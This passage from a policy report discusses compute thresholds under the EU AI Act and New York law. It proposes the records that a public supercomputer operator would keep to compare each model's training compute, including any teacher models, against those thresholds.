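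Supporters of thresholds accept much of this criticism. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using compute as a first filter, which requires only a rough link between compute and capability. More compute still tends to produce a more capable model. Better algorithms also help developers with the most compute, so very large runs remain a sensible place to look for the most capable models.

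Recent decisions suggest that lawmakers find this convincing. In 2025 the Commission called compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one available, and promised to look for alternatives that smaller developers could use. When New York amended its act in 2026, it kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped a separate test based on the cost of the compute. These choices are weak evidence that compute tracks capability well, because lawmakers may simply find it convenient.

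The dispute in Brussels is mostly about where to set the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, and that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to a change, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

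The defence works better for models above a threshold than for those below it. Training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a good reason to examine a model, but 5 × 10^24 FLOP is weak evidence that a model is harmless, especially if it was distilled from a much larger one. Public awards mostly produce models in this lower range, where the starting model and any teacher model may be more informative than the size of the award.

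### What an operator would have to record

The operator of a public supercomputer would need a record for each model, as well as each project, to compare an award with a threshold. It can use its logs to find how many hours a project used and on which chips. The project team would have to declare what it trained, what model it started from, if any, and what compute it used elsewhere. The table shows a possible record for the university's Llama project.

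| Item | Entry in the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Project and responsible organisation | the university, not acting for Meta | decides whether the EU treats the work as a modification by someone else |
| Starting model and its training compute | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | sets the one-third limit and identifies post-training under MIRI's draft |
| Hours used, chip and utilisation | 1.4 million on GH200s at 40% | gives the FLOP from this award |
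| FLOP used to update parameters | 2.0 × 10^24 | excludes tests and failed experiments |
| FLOP used to write private training data | none | counts towards the EU's 10^25 |
| Compute from other awards or clusters | none | prevents the team from splitting the total |
| Teacher models | none | reveals distillation, which the totals leave out |
| Cumulative FLOP | 4.0 × 10^25 | allows comparison with 10^25 and 10^26 |

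The record should use hours spent rather than hours awarded, since a project may not use its full allocation. It should also list each training run separately, because MIRI's limits apply to individual runs. Compute from outside the award can easily be the largest entry. For instance, if Domyn trained the EUROPA model on its own Colosseum machine, most of the total would not appear in EuroHPC's logs.

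Much of this would add little work for a team that must already comply with the AI Act. A provider that notifies the Commission must report its estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so an operator could reasonably ask for a closer check once a model's total came within 30% of a threshold.

EuroHPC could collect actual training compute figures in the report it already requires after each allocation, and ABCI could collect them in its annual reports from users. These reports arrive too late for rules that apply before or during training, so an operator would also need an estimate with the application and an updated total whenever a team asked for more hours.
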